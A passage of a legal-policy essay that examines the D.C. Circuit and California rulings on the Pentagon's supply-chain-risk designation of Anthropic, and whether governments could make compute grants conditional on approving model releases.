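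On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, ruling on the other statute, upheld the designation by two votes to one. That statute defines a supply-chain risk partly by the danger that someone will "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this definition requires bad intent. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, the majority read "manipulate" to mean simply arranging or controlling something skilfully, so the test was "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". On the speech claim, the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the company's position on contract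 terms.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

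The appeals ruling gives the government only limited support for a release veto. The Pentagon was deciding what to allow in its own systems, and a customer may refuse a product even if it could not ban others from buying it. When the same court declined to suspend the designation in April, it stressed that judges should not manage how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict". That reason hardly applies to releasing a chatbot to the public. But the ruling suggests that the D.C. Circuit, which would hear appeals over the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, will read security statutes broadly and defer to officials' assessments.

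The California ruling bears on releases more directly. The protected speech was what Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in public, and Lin did not hold that Claude or its weights are speech. Even a regulator with clear authority over releases could therefore lose if it delayed a model because the developer had criticised the government. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected expression. An honest regulator accused of retaliation would find it easier to win if it had written down its reasons before the decision.

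### Conditions on publicly supplied computing power

A government could also get a veto by contract. It might offer a developer time on a public supercomputer on condition that the government approves any model trained there before release. A developer that disliked the terms could train elsewhere, so the condition would be easier to defend than a law that binds everyone. Rules about public property, grants and contracts are also generally exempt from the federal notice-and-comment requirement, so officials could quickly update the tests a model must pass.

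The Constitution still limits such terms. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving US money to fight HIV and AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may decide what its money pays for but may not use it to control what recipients say outside the programme. TPAF (2026), a taxpayers' group that backed Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, cited that case and argued that the Pentagon had imposed unconstitutional conditions beyond the contract at issue.

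The scope of the condition therefore matters. Suppose an agency supplies $50 million of computing time to train one model. A requirement for approval before the developer releases that model, or a version built from its weights, applies to what the public paid for. If models count as speech, a court would probably reject a requirement for approval of every model the company trains on its own machines, because it would use the $50 million to regulate the rest of the company's business.

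Lin's ruling makes a related distinction between the government acting as a customer and as a sovereign. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers. But Hegseth had also tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business, and she treated that as an exercise of sovereign power owed no special deference. An agency could withdraw its own computers from a developer that broke the terms, but it would have a much weaker legal case if it told private cloud companies to stop serving the developer. The developer's criticism of the president would not be a lawful reason to withdraw the computers either.

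Before training began, the contract would have to set out the tests, the deadline and the developer's right to appeal. Otherwise officials could add demands after the developer had spent months on the model and could no longer easily leave. If the government controlled most of the computing power available to developers, their consent would mean little, and a court might treat the terms as regulation.

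A veto of this kind could work well for universities and small companies that can't afford their own computers. If they train a model on a government machine, the agency can keep the weights there until it approves their release, which is much more effective than suing after someone has published them. But the veto wouldn't cover the leading developers as long as they can buy enough computing power privately.
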